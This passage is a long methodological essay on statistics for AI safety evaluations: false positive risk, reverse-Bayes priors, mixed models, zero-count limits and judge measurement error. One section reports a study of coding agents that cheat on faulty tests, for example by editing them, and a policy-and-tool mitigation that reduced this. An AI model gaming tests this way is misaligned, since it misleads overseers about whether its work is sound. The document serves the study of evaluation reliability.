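| Assumption about a mitigation that has an effect | Bayes factor for the null | False positive risk, 50% prior | False positive risk, 10% prior |
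|---|---|---|---|
| Effects follow a bell curve around zero, of the most favorable width | 0.37 | 27% | 77% |
| Any single peak at zero, symmetric (Sellke and colleagues) | 0.31 | 24% | 74% |
| A change of exactly 5.9 points (Colquhoun's method) | 0.27 | 21% | 71% |
| Most favorable effect, in the expected direction | 0.09 | 8% | 45% |

Colquhoun compared three methods at p = 0.05 and, with a 50% prior, got false positive risks of 23% to 29%, which lead to much the same conclusions. But all three methods treat the direction of the effect as unknown, so their agreement is little evidence for that assumption. Direction also matters under the p-less-than reading. If developers announce only reductions, about half of the 45 false alarms among the 1,000 mitigations go unreported, and the false positive risk at 80% power falls from 36% to 22%.

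The 24% figure is therefore only as reliable as the symmetry assumption behind it. The more general claim is more robust, because even the most lenient row of the table gives a false positive risk more than twice the p-value, and the risk is at least 5% in every row.

### Working backwards to the prior

Each of these figures still requires a prior, and the developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on one. With the reverse-Bayes method, the evaluator instead chooses an acceptable false positive risk and calculates the prior probability needed to reach it. Readers can then decide whether that prior is believable.

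The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it in 1950 to extrasensory perception, where believers and skeptics were unlikely to agree on a prior. Suppose someone claims to sense random digits and names three in a row correctly. This would happen by chance once in 1,000 attempts, so the Bayes factor is 1,000. Anyone who started with odds worse than 1 to 1,000 can still think that extrasensory perception is probably not real. After 20 correct digits, a skeptic could still think so only after starting with odds worse than 1 to 10²⁰. Each side can use the calculation to see what prior odds it has to defend, though this doesn't settle who is right.

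For a significance test, the formula is

prior odds needed = (1 − F)/F × Bayes factor for the null hypothesis

where F is the acceptable false positive risk. If F is 5%, the first term is 19. In the invented example, 19 × 0.3125 gives odds of 5.94 to 1, or a prior of 86%. Because 0.3125 is a lower bound, a 5% false positive risk requires a prior of at least 86%. To reach it, the evaluator must have been nearly certain that the mitigation worked before testing it. With the lenient bound for effects in the expected direction, the required prior falls to 63%, which is still higher than Colquhoun would allow without hard evidence.

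Colquhoun's 2017 paper gives a required prior of 87% for a p-value near 0.05 and 16 measurements per group, close to the 86% in the invented example. A false positive risk of 1% would need a prior of 98%. Colquhoun takes the method from Robert Matthews, who proposed it for clinical research in 2001, and notes similar work by Leonhard Held.

A developer with good evidence might be able to defend a prior of 86%. If the same system prompt had reduced harmful responses in nine of ten earlier models, a high prior for the next model would be reasonable. A high prior would be much harder to defend for a training method that nobody has tried before. The evaluator publishes the prior, so readers can reject it. Some critics say that working backwards invites cheating, because researchers can choose whatever prior gives them the conclusion they want, but that complaint would be fair only if the prior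 stayed hidden.

Colquhoun illustrates the method with a study in *Science* that found that magnetic stimulation of the brain improved memory, with p = 0.043. The 2017 paper assumes adequate power and calculates a minimum false positive risk of 23% and a required prior of 85%. The 2018 paper uses the study's reported effect and sample size, which imply a power of 54%, and calculates a risk of 18% and a required prior of 81%. The result is unconvincing either way, but the second digit of these percentages should not be given much weight.

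In his 2017 paper, Colquhoun recommended reporting the required prior, but by the 2018 paper he preferred the minimum false positive risk, because it takes fewer words to report and is less likely to turn 5% into a new pass mark. The evaluator in the invented example could write that the harm rate fell by 4.5 points (95% interval 0.4 to 8.6, p = 0.034), and that the false positive risk is at least 24% even if the mitigation was as likely as not to work. A careful evaluator would add that this figure assumes symmetric effects.

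### How skeptical a reader would have to be

So far, the prior has been a single probability that the mitigation works. Matthews also developed a reverse-Bayes method for effect sizes, the Analysis of Credibility, which takes a significant confidence interval and calculates how skeptical a reader would have to be to remain unconvinced.

The method represents the skeptic by a bell curve of plausible effects centered on zero. A narrow curve belongs to someone who thinks that only tiny effects are plausible. Combining the curve with the data gives a new 95% interval for the effect, and the method finds the width at which this interval just touches zero. If the original confidence interval runs from L to U, the skeptic's 95% range extends on either side of zero by

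scepticism limit = (U − L)² / (4√(U × L))

Held and colleagues apply this to RECOVERY, a trial of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. The odds of death were about 41% lower with the drugs, a log odds ratio of −0.53, with an interval from −0.82 to −0.25. The interval is 0.57 wide, so the scepticism limit is 0.57²/(4√(0.82 × 0.25)), or 0.18, which corresponds to a 16% reduction in the odds of death. Doctors with good reason to think a larger reduction implausible could still reject the trial's finding.

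Held and colleagues also show that the skeptic's position carries the same weight as an imaginary earlier trial in which 389 of 1,037 patients died in each group. That trial would be about twice the size of RECOVERY, so a skeptic would need a lot of contrary evidence.

The invented example does much worse. With unrounded limits of 0.366 and 8.634 points, its scepticism limit is about 9.6 points. The harm rate started at 15%, so a 9.6-point drop would remove almost two-thirds of the harmful responses. Readers who thought such a large effect unlikely, probably including most people who have tested mitigations, can reasonably remain unconvinced. Moderate doubt is enough because the lower end of the interval is so close to zero.

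### Findings with nothing to compare them to

Matthews proposed a test of intrinsic credibility for cases where there is no earlier evidence for judging the skeptic's range, as with an entirely new kind of mitigation. To pass, the estimate must fall outside that range. RECOVERY's estimate of −0.53 passes because it is far outside ±0.18, while the invented drop of 4.5 points fails because it is well inside ±9.6. At the 5% level, a finding passes Matthews's test if its p-value is 0.013 or less. Held's stricter version also accounts for the estimate's uncertainty and requires a p-value of about 0.0056 or less.

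Readers can apply Held's version without software by dividing the confidence limit farther from zero by the one nearer zero. A result passes if this ratio is below 5.8. RECOVERY passes with a ratio of about 3.3, and the invented example fails with a ratio of about 24.

Held also showed that this stricter version is connected to Killeen's proposed measure, the probability that a repeat of the study would find an effect in the same direction. For the invented example, it is 93%. A mitigation that did nothing would repeat its direction half the time. The probability can be this high even though the false positive risk is at least 24% from a 50% prior, because the 93% calculation gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero. The 93% means that the harm rate would probably go down again in a second evaluation, not that the result would be significant 93% of the time.

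The Analysis of Credibility can also show what outside evidence would make a nonsignificant result credible. REMAP-CAP, a smaller trial of corticosteroids, found lower mortality, but its interval included zero. Held and colleagues calculate that its result becomes credible when combined with outside evidence for a reduction in the odds of death somewhere between 0% and 85%. The range is so wide because the trial was small and provides only weak evidence. A safety team whose promising filter narrowly misses significance could use the same calculation instead of reporting that the filter had no effect.

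A later version by Samuel Pawel and Held replaces intervals with Bayes factors. It finds the skeptic's curve that would make the evidence no longer compelling, for example by weakening the Bayes factor to 10 to 1 against the null hypothesis. RECOVERY's evidence could be as strong as 149 to 1, so there is compelling evidence for a skeptic to challenge. In the invented example, the Bayes factor never exceeds 2.7 to 1, however wide the curve is.

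### A precedent in security research

In *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False*, Groß (2021) applied these measures to a field close to AI safety. He recalculated the strength of evidence for 431 statistical tests from studies, published between 2006 and 2016, of how people use and respond to security technology. After corrections for multiple comparisons, 142 tests had positive results. Assuming that 20% of the effects tested were real and that Ioannidis's bias term was 30%, Groß estimated that 94 of the 142 results (66%) were false.

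This estimate depends heavily on the two assumed values. With them, Ioannidis's model gives a false positive risk of at least 55% for every significant result, even one from a perfect experiment. The conclusion that most results are false therefore follows from the assumptions alone, and the data only raised the figure from 55% to 66%.

Groß's other two measures are more informative about the studies themselves because neither requires an assumed prior. The median Bayes factor was 5.21 in favor of a real effect, and 48% of the positive results needed a prior of at least 50% to reach a 5% false positive risk. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a Bayes factor of 5.21 requires a prior of about 78% to reach that risk, so at least half the results should have needed more than 50%. They still show that many of the published findings were weak. They may even overstate the strength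 of the evidence, because Groß had planned to use the p-equals reading but had to use p-less-than when many papers lacked the necessary data.

A brief search found no AI safety evaluations that report a false positive risk or a reverse-Bayes prior, but it was too limited to show that none exist. Repeating Groß's study with safety evaluations would currently be difficult. Groß could extract usable tests from only 54 of the 123 papers that gave sample sizes, and most language-model benchmark papers report no statistics, according to the survey that Arawjo cites.

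## The case for estimating harm rates with explicit models

Many statisticians think evaluators should estimate how much a mitigation reduces the harm rate and explain where the uncertainty comes from. They object to significance tests and false positive risks because both start from the possibility that the mitigation does nothing. A new system prompt changes the input to every response, so its effect on the harm rate is very unlikely to be exactly zero. A team deciding whether to deploy the prompt needs to know whether the rate falls by half a point or by eight. Once readers know that the interval runs from 0.4 to 8.6 points, calling the result "significant" adds no information.

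An estimate also lets researchers calculate the probability that a mitigation lowers the harm rate by a given amount, which a test doesn't provide. Suppose every size of change was equally plausible before the evaluation (a flat prior). In the invented example, the probability is then 98% that the mitigation lowers the harm rate at all, 76% that it lowers it by more than 3 points, and 41% that it lowers it by more than 5.

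The 98% comes from a flat prior, which gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero, so it is compatible with a false positive risk of at least 24%. Someone who thinks many mitigations have practically no effect has good reason to distrust the 98%.

### Which requests the harm rate describes

A harm rate of 15% on 400 requests can describe just those requests, or it can estimate the rate for all the similar requests that the evaluator might have used. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for tests of accuracy. The report, AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a model's score on a fixed set of questions its benchmark accuracy, and its expected score on all questions of that kind its generalized accuracy.

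The harm rate on a fixed benchmark and the harm rate over all similar requests need different intervals. The benchmark rate is uncertain only because the model's responses are random, and that uncertainty would practically disappear if the evaluator sampled a million responses to every request. The rate over all similar requests would still be uncertain, because another 400 requests might have been easier or harder to refuse.

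The usual standard error, √(r(1 − r)/n), is valid for the population of similar requests. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that it is too large for a fixed benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly over the population.

A company that checks each new model against a list of known failures can reasonably use the fixed rate. The claim that a mitigation "reduces harmful outputs" also applies to requests that weren't tested, so it requires the wider interval. Even that interval covers only requests like those in the benchmark. Kaur points out that a benchmark result puts no limit on the harm rate among real users unless the evaluator adds an assumption connecting benchmark requests to real use.

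Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four cases in which a response was worse than a standard refusal, in a test of 328 prompts with five sampled responses each. Kaur calculates that the share of prompts that produce such a response lies between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive responses, though, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the harm rate per response.

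### A model of one response

A mixed model describes the probability p that a single response is harmful:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + βM + u + v

M is 1 with the mitigation and 0 without it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the right side adds up to.

- α is the log odds of a harmful response to a typical prompt without the mitigation.
- β is the change in the log odds due to the mitigation, and is negative if the mitigation works.
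- u is different for each prompt, and measures how much more easily that prompt draws harmful responses than others in its family.
- v is different for each prompt family, such as all the paraphrases of one request.

The evaluator assumes that the values of u and v each follow a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. A wide curve for v means that some kinds of request are much more dangerous than others.

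The invented example has no recorded families, so v drops out. The estimate of β depends only on requests whose labels changed. The odds of a harmful response fall to 27/45, or 0.6, of their earlier value, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.97. The standard deviation of u is about 1.5. For a typical request, the probability of a harmful response falls from about 9% to 5%. For a request one standard deviation riskier, it falls from 29% to 20%. Averaged over all requests, the fitted probabilities match the observed rates of 15% and 10.5%.

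The fitted model also shows how far apart the two kinds of interval are. This table gives them for the harm rate before the mitigation, supposing that the estimate stays at 15%:

| 95% interval for the harm rate on | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| These 400 requests | 11.9% to 18.1% | 14.7% to 15.3% |
| All similar requests | 11.5% to 18.5% | 13.3% to 16.7% |

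The two intervals for the 4.5-point drop are almost identical because the model assumes the mitigation multiplies the odds by the same factor for every request. If the mitigation worked on some topics and did nothing on others, the intervals would differ, and the evaluator would need to add a term that lets β vary between families.

### Mixed models in safety evaluations

Some safety researchers already fit such models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a term for each prompt, and *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which studies how chatbots respond to delusional and distressed users, includes terms for the simulated user and the conversation. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of language models that give in to pressure from users, differences between test items account for about 45% of the variation on the log-odds scale. The odds for an item one standard deviation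 above average are about five times those for an average item.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, uses a mixed model to test a way of reducing cheating by coding agents. These agents sometimes cheat when the tests for their code are faulty, for example by editing the tests. Gomez gave eight AI models a written policy against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests. Each AI model attempted nine problems five times, with and without the policy and tool, and the share of attempts with cheating fell from 23.6% to 5.3%.

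The mixed model puts the odds of cheating 9.2 times higher without the mitigation, with an interval from 5.0 to 16.8, while the raw rates give an odds ratio of 5.5. Both are correct, but the mixed model's ratio compares attempts by the same AI model at the same problem. The raw ratio is smaller because it averages over easy and hard problems first. In the invented example, the corresponding ratios are 1.67 and 1.50. The cheating rate fell by a factor of about 4.5 with the mitigation, so neither of Gomez's odds ratios should be read as the reduction in the rate.

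Evaluators can avoid this confusion by converting the result back into probabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measures how much language models help beginners with biology tasks, does this by averaging its statistical model's predictions over participants and questions.

Gomez chose a mixed model to generalize to other AI models and faulty problems, but calls that generalization suggestive because nine problems are too few to show how much such problems vary. Baseline cheating rates on those nine ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. The assumption of one common effect is also doubtful, because Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often than at baseline when it had only the policy or only the tool.

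### What NIST found

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave estimates similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Averaging several answers per question also narrowed the intervals, though by less. In the simulations, where the true accuracy was known, the mixed models recovered it.

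The statistical models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models scored about 83% on both a set of reasoning questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Their performance varied more from question to question on the tables, while their repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the fallacies.

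This difference could determine how a developer responds to a harm rate. If a 15% rate comes from a few requests that nearly always produce harmful output, the developer can look for what those requests have in common. If it comes from many requests that occasionally produce harmful output, an attacker only has to keep trying, and removing the worst requests from the test set would hide the problem.

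NIST's evidence comes from accuracy tests, where right and wrong answers are both common. But harmful responses are often rare, which makes mixed models harder to fit.

### Partial pooling

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a Bayesian version of this approach. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical models with several levels, such as questions within topics within domains. The evaluator gives each unknown quantity a prior, and the software combines the priors with the data to calculate which values are most plausible.

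Partial pooling combines information across the levels. Suppose the average harm rate over many topics is 15%, and the model responds safely to all ten requests on one topic. An estimate from that topic alone would be 0%, and one that ignored topics would be 15%. A partially pooled estimate lies between them, and its position depends on how much topics differ. If the overall average gets as much weight as ten requests, the estimate is 7.5%. With the same weighting, it would be 1.4% if the model had responded safely to 100 requests on that topic.

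For this reason, Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single task for an AI agent costs hundreds of dollars. However, any information missing from those data points has to come from the other topics or from the prior.

In one worked example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy is 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the coding and reasoning estimates.

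This is a choice about what "overall" means, although Luettgau and colleagues present it as a correction. If a safety test set has 300 requests about fraud and 100 about weapons, counting every request equally gives fraud three times the weight of weapons, while counting every topic equally gives them the same weight. An evaluator should choose the weights deliberately instead of accepting the software's default.

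### Small evaluations and a simpler interval

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to support their case against normal approximations. They drew 100 true success rates at random, generated 200 datasets of each size for each rate, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard "95%" interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

That shortfall is small, but it is an average over true rates from 0% to 100%. Safety evaluators usually work near the bottom of that range, where the approximation is worst. If the true harm rate is 2%, an evaluator with 100 independent prompts will see no harmful responses 13% of the time, and the standard formula then gives an interval of zero width.

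For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. For questions that come in related groups, only their Bayesian model, which represents the groups explicitly, had the right coverage at every size they tried. They also recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

In September 2026, Arawjo found that the Bonett–Price interval, which needs only a short formula, did better than this paired Bayesian method. It had higher coverage in the worst simulated conditions, controlled the type I error rate better and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 items, probably because it draws 10,000 guesses from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer of them fit as the data accumulate. A better algorithm could fix that, so this result is not an argument against Bayesian estimation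 in general.

In the invented example, the Bonett–Price interval is 0.3 to 8.6 points and the standard one is 0.4 to 8.6. The choice of interval hardly matters with 400 prompts and dozens of changed labels.

### "No harmful outputs remained"

An evaluation that finds no harmful responses still leaves room for a harm rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent prompts all get safe responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

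upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 520 prompts, the exact formula gives Kaur's one-sided limit of 0.57%, or about one harmful response in 174. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end, so it runs from 0% to 0.71%. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives almost the same one-sided limit.

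Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful responses to 520 prompts 59% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, an evaluator would need 2,995 prompts. The harm rates someone thought plausible beforehand also affect how much a clean result should change their mind.

Gomez reports that the combined mitigation eliminated cheating "entirely" for six of the eight models. Each of those six made five attempts at each of nine problems, and none of the 45 attempts involved cheating. The upper limit on each model's cheating rate would be 6.4% if the attempts were independent, but 28% if a model always behaved the same way on the same problem, because the 45 attempts would then count as only nine results.

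Some published zeros don't allow even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean that nothing happened. Two harmful responses in 1,000 also round to 0%. The audit also found that developers count different things. Anthropic counted tasks in one result, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted challenges in a report on Gemini, with 5 to 30 attempts at each.

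A developer who wants to claim that harm is rare can first decide how rare it has to be. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats such a claim as a one-sided test of whether the true rate is below a chosen threshold. When a capability is absent, checking the results as they arrive can reduce the number of trials by up to 40% on average. The paper also found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

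### The assumptions that models add

Critics object that a mixed model makes more questionable assumptions than the approach it replaces, which already makes some. NIST acknowledges that its narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions and on a well-specified model.

For example, the bell curve assumed for prompts may be wrong. When Luettgau and colleagues tested AI agents on a set of difficult tasks, the agents usually either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on all of them. An ordinary model fitted these results poorly, and one that allowed for all-or-nothing tasks fitted better. The team could discover this because it had written down its assumptions and could check them against the data.

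Priors can distort estimates more in small evaluations. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, the prior implies that accuracy in different domains typically differs by only a few percentage points. The actual gap was 37 points, but there were thousands of questions, enough to override the prior. With 20 questions in each domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates to within a few points of each other. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which is most important for the small evaluations they hope to help.

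Mixed models can also fail when a mitigation works very well. If no harmful responses remain in some group, the best-fitting value of β for that group is minus infinity. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* switches to a regression that penalizes extreme values when this happens. An evaluator who chooses such a substitute after seeing the results has one more way to pick a favorable answer.

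For data as simple as the invented example, the mixed model adds little. Its estimate of β uses the same changed labels as McNemar's test, and most readers would find an interval for the paired difference more useful than an odds ratio. The model is worth its extra assumptions when an evaluator has repeated responses, several prompt families or several language models, because a simple test has to ignore part of that structure or average over it.

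### Intervals read as tests

The other objection is that readers will check whether the interval includes zero and ignore the rest. Bowyer and colleagues note that, for standard intervals and tests, this is the same as checking whether p is below 0.05.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, models given instructions suited to the user had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 for models without them. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. *PresenceBench* reports all of this, calls the finding "hypothesis-generating" and, because the interval includes zero, makes no claim that the instructions reduce safety. Caution is reasonable with only seven failures, but most of the interval lies on the side of more harm, and a deployer should worry about a possible increase of 15 points even if there may be no increase.

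HiBayES has a similar weakness. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models differ if their intervals don't overlap, and that they perform equally if one interval lies inside the other. The rule about overlap repeats a mistake that Greenland and colleagues list, and would make the invented example inconclusive. The rule for equal performance is worse, because a small test makes it easier to satisfy. If the evaluator had tested the mitigation on only 20 requests and found two harmful responses, the interval would run from about 3% to 30%. It would contain the interval from before the mitigation, so the evaluator could declare the two harm rates equal.

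People who approve or reject mitigations need a rule, and an interval can supply one if they first decide what size of effect matters. *SafeStart* (2026), which presents a method meant to prevent a loss of safety when developers make a model cheaper to run, sets a margin of 3 percentage points in advance. The method passes if the upper end of a 90% interval for the increase in harm is below that margin. In the invented example, a deployer who required a reduction of at least 3 points would have to reject the mitigation or ask for more data, because the lower end of the interval is only 0.4 points.

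## The case that measurement error matters more than significance

In the invented example, the interval of 0.4 to 8.6 points, the p-value of 0.034 and any false positive risk calculated from that p-value all depend on the 800 labels being correct. Some researchers think chance is often the smaller problem, because a judge that mislabels responses, or a test set that doesn't really measure harm, can produce an apparent reduction that no significance test would show to be false.

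Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 harmful requests. According to an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%, with a p-value of about 0.004. The original team also had people check the responses, and by these human labels the rates were 92% and 90%, with a p-value of about 0.38. The judge had underrated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by less than 5.

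A p-value of 0.004 would pass even Held's strict test of intrinsic credibility. With a 50% prior, its false positive risk is at least about 6%. Neither calculation would show that the judge was harder on one model than on the other. Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the automated figures from a chart, and note that the original paper's conclusions also rest on larger internal tests.

### What the rate is a rate of

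Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are flawed regardless of their p-values. An attack success rate is a harm rate measured while someone is trying to get around a model's safeguards. To compare such rates, they argue, the underlying quantities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the observed rates must be valid measurements of those quantities.

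Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, that did not meet this condition. The first method in effect succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second had only one response per request. This is similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

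The same choice can make a mitigation look strong or weak. In the model fitted to the invented example, the probability of a harmful response to a typical request falls from about 9% to 5%. The probability that at least one of 50 sampled responses to that request is harmful falls from about 99% to 92%. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "harm rate" can't tell which one the evaluator reported.

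The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests, written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering this doesn't make a model unsafe, but a mitigation that makes the model refuse would be recorded as a safety improvement.

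Beyer and colleagues describe similar problems across the field. Commonly used test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often test on a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without documenting how they chose it. The requests tend to be short, in English and very similar in structure. A mitigation may reduce harm on requests in that style but do little when the same requests are phrased differently.

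Undocumented settings also affect the measured success rate of an attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 100 requests, and varied details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a competent researcher might have used, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. With 100 requests, some of the 14-point range could be chance, but chance can hardly explain the fall to 47%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the model with and without the mitigation under identical settings, instead of taking the "before" figure from another paper.

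### A judge whose errors change with the mitigation

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false flag rate is the share of safe responses that it labels harmful. On average,

measured harm rate = sensitivity × true harm rate + false flag rate × (1 − true harm rate)

If the judge's sensitivity and false flag rate stay the same after the mitigation, the measured drop is the true drop multiplied by the difference between those two rates. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false flag rate of 5%, a true drop of 6 points would show up as 4.5 points. Such a judge makes mitigations look weaker than they are and real effects harder to detect, but it can't create a reduction where there is none, and it doesn't make false positive findings more common.

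Measurement error can distort a comparison when the judge's error rates differ between conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false flag rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" on both would therefore falsely reassure readers.

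In the invented example, the judge labeled 60 responses harmful before the mitigation and 42 after it. Either of these judges would produce those counts from a mitigation that does nothing:

| | Truly harmful | Harmful and caught | Safe but flagged | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, before | 75 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Judge A, after | 75 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Judge B, before | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
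| Judge B, after | 30 | 30 | 12 | 42 |

Judge A catches 80% of the harmful responses before the mitigation and 56% afterwards, perhaps because the new system prompt makes the model wrap the same harmful content in warnings. Judge B catches every harmful response both times, but its false flag rate falls from 8.1% to 3.2%, perhaps because the model now refuses in plainer words. Judge B's change is much smaller but has the same effect because there are many more safe responses than harmful ones. When harm is rare, evaluators should probably worry about false flags first.

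A larger test makes the false drop more statistically significant. With the same judge and 1,600 requests instead of 400, the expected label changes would be 180 improvements and 108 deteriorations, with a p-value of about 0.00002. With 4,000 requests, the interval would run from 3.2 to 5.8 points, although the true drop is zero. Having a second team repeat the evaluation doesn't help if it uses the same judge. Even a null test on the unmodified model would not detect the problem, because the judge's errors change only when the mitigation changes the responses.

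There are good reasons to expect a mitigation to change the judge's error rate. Beyer and colleagues point out that a mitigation can make a model's responses unlike anything in the judge's training data. They cite a team that found judges wrongly flagged responses as harmful more often for models with one kind of safety training than for ordinary models, which would make that training look less effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team whose judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judge error can therefore make a mitigation look better or worse than it is, and the evaluator can't tell which by reasoning alone.

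### How far judges disagree

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers that test models with adversarial requests. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the classifier or judge they used.

The team then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The harm rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. Llama 2 was significantly more harmful according to one judge, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. Llama 3 was significantly more harmful according to another, even after the correction. Under human labels, the two models' harm rates were 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference.

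Some of this disagreement was about what counts as harmful. Several judges did not flag an absurd fake news story that others did. Some of it was error, as when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff also changed the measured rate. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

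The human labels came from one member of the team, so they are more a reference point than the truth. The judges did agree where the difference was large, with all eight ranking the same attack higher by between 58 and 91 points. Judge error of a few points can reverse a comparison between 4% and 5%, but not one between 5% and 90%.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested how the choice of judge affects the measured safety gain from a prompt for medical questions. The prompt tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, and to avoid a definite diagnosis when the evidence is insufficient. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each answered 300 questions with and without the prompt. A small OpenAI model then judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident.

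The rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points (calculated before rounding), with an interval of 21.8 to 27.7. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the drop was 13.1 points. Chance could shift the first estimate by about 3 points in either direction, while changing the judge shifted it by almost 12. Across a larger set of 3,534 answers that both judges scored, the first judge labeled 1,147 unsafe that the second labeled safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

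Clinicians who didn't know which judge had given which verdict mostly agreed with the second judge. Two of them could assess 46 of the disputed answers, and they called all 46 safe. Afrasyab excluded a third clinician's ratings of these answers as unreliable. In a separate sample, the first judge caught all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe, but cleared only 55% of the safe ones.

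That 55% can't be right for the whole study. A judge that wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers would report a rate of at least 45% however the models answered, and this one reported 24.7% with the new prompt. Its false flag rate must have been lower for at least some of the answers. If it was lower mainly for those written with the new prompt, part of the 24.7-point drop is an artifact like Judge B's.

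The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The unsafe rate fell under both judges, and two rewordings of the prompt worked about as well as the original. Afrasyab also tested whether the first judge rated responses as safer just because of the prompt's section headings. When the prompt kept those headings but added an instruction to commit to an answer, the unsafe rate rose to 80%, so the headings alone were not enough to get a safe rating.

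The study also counts declining to answer as safe, even when the question has a clear answer, and a perfect judge would not have fixed this measurement problem. On 330 cases with complete information, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% with the prompt. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell from 75% to 17%. Another automated judge produced these figures, so they need checking too. Afrasyab is the only author, and a company he founded paid for the work.

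### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Researchers usually defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with human raters on a sample, then run statistical tests on its labels as if people had made them. Arawjo tested this practice by simulating judges with known faults, such as a preference for longer answers, in experiments where the true difference between conditions was zero. Arawjo varied the judge's bias and noise and recorded how often an ordinary test on its scores was significant.

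For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the type I error rate (which the paper calls "false positive risk") was highest when agreement with people was about 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Researchers conventionally call agreement in that range almost perfect. The error rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

The likely reason is that noise lowers a judge's agreement with people but also makes its bias harder to detect. As the noise falls, agreement rises and the bias is more likely to appear in the test as a difference between the conditions. In the simulations, the error rate stayed at 5% when the judges had no bias.

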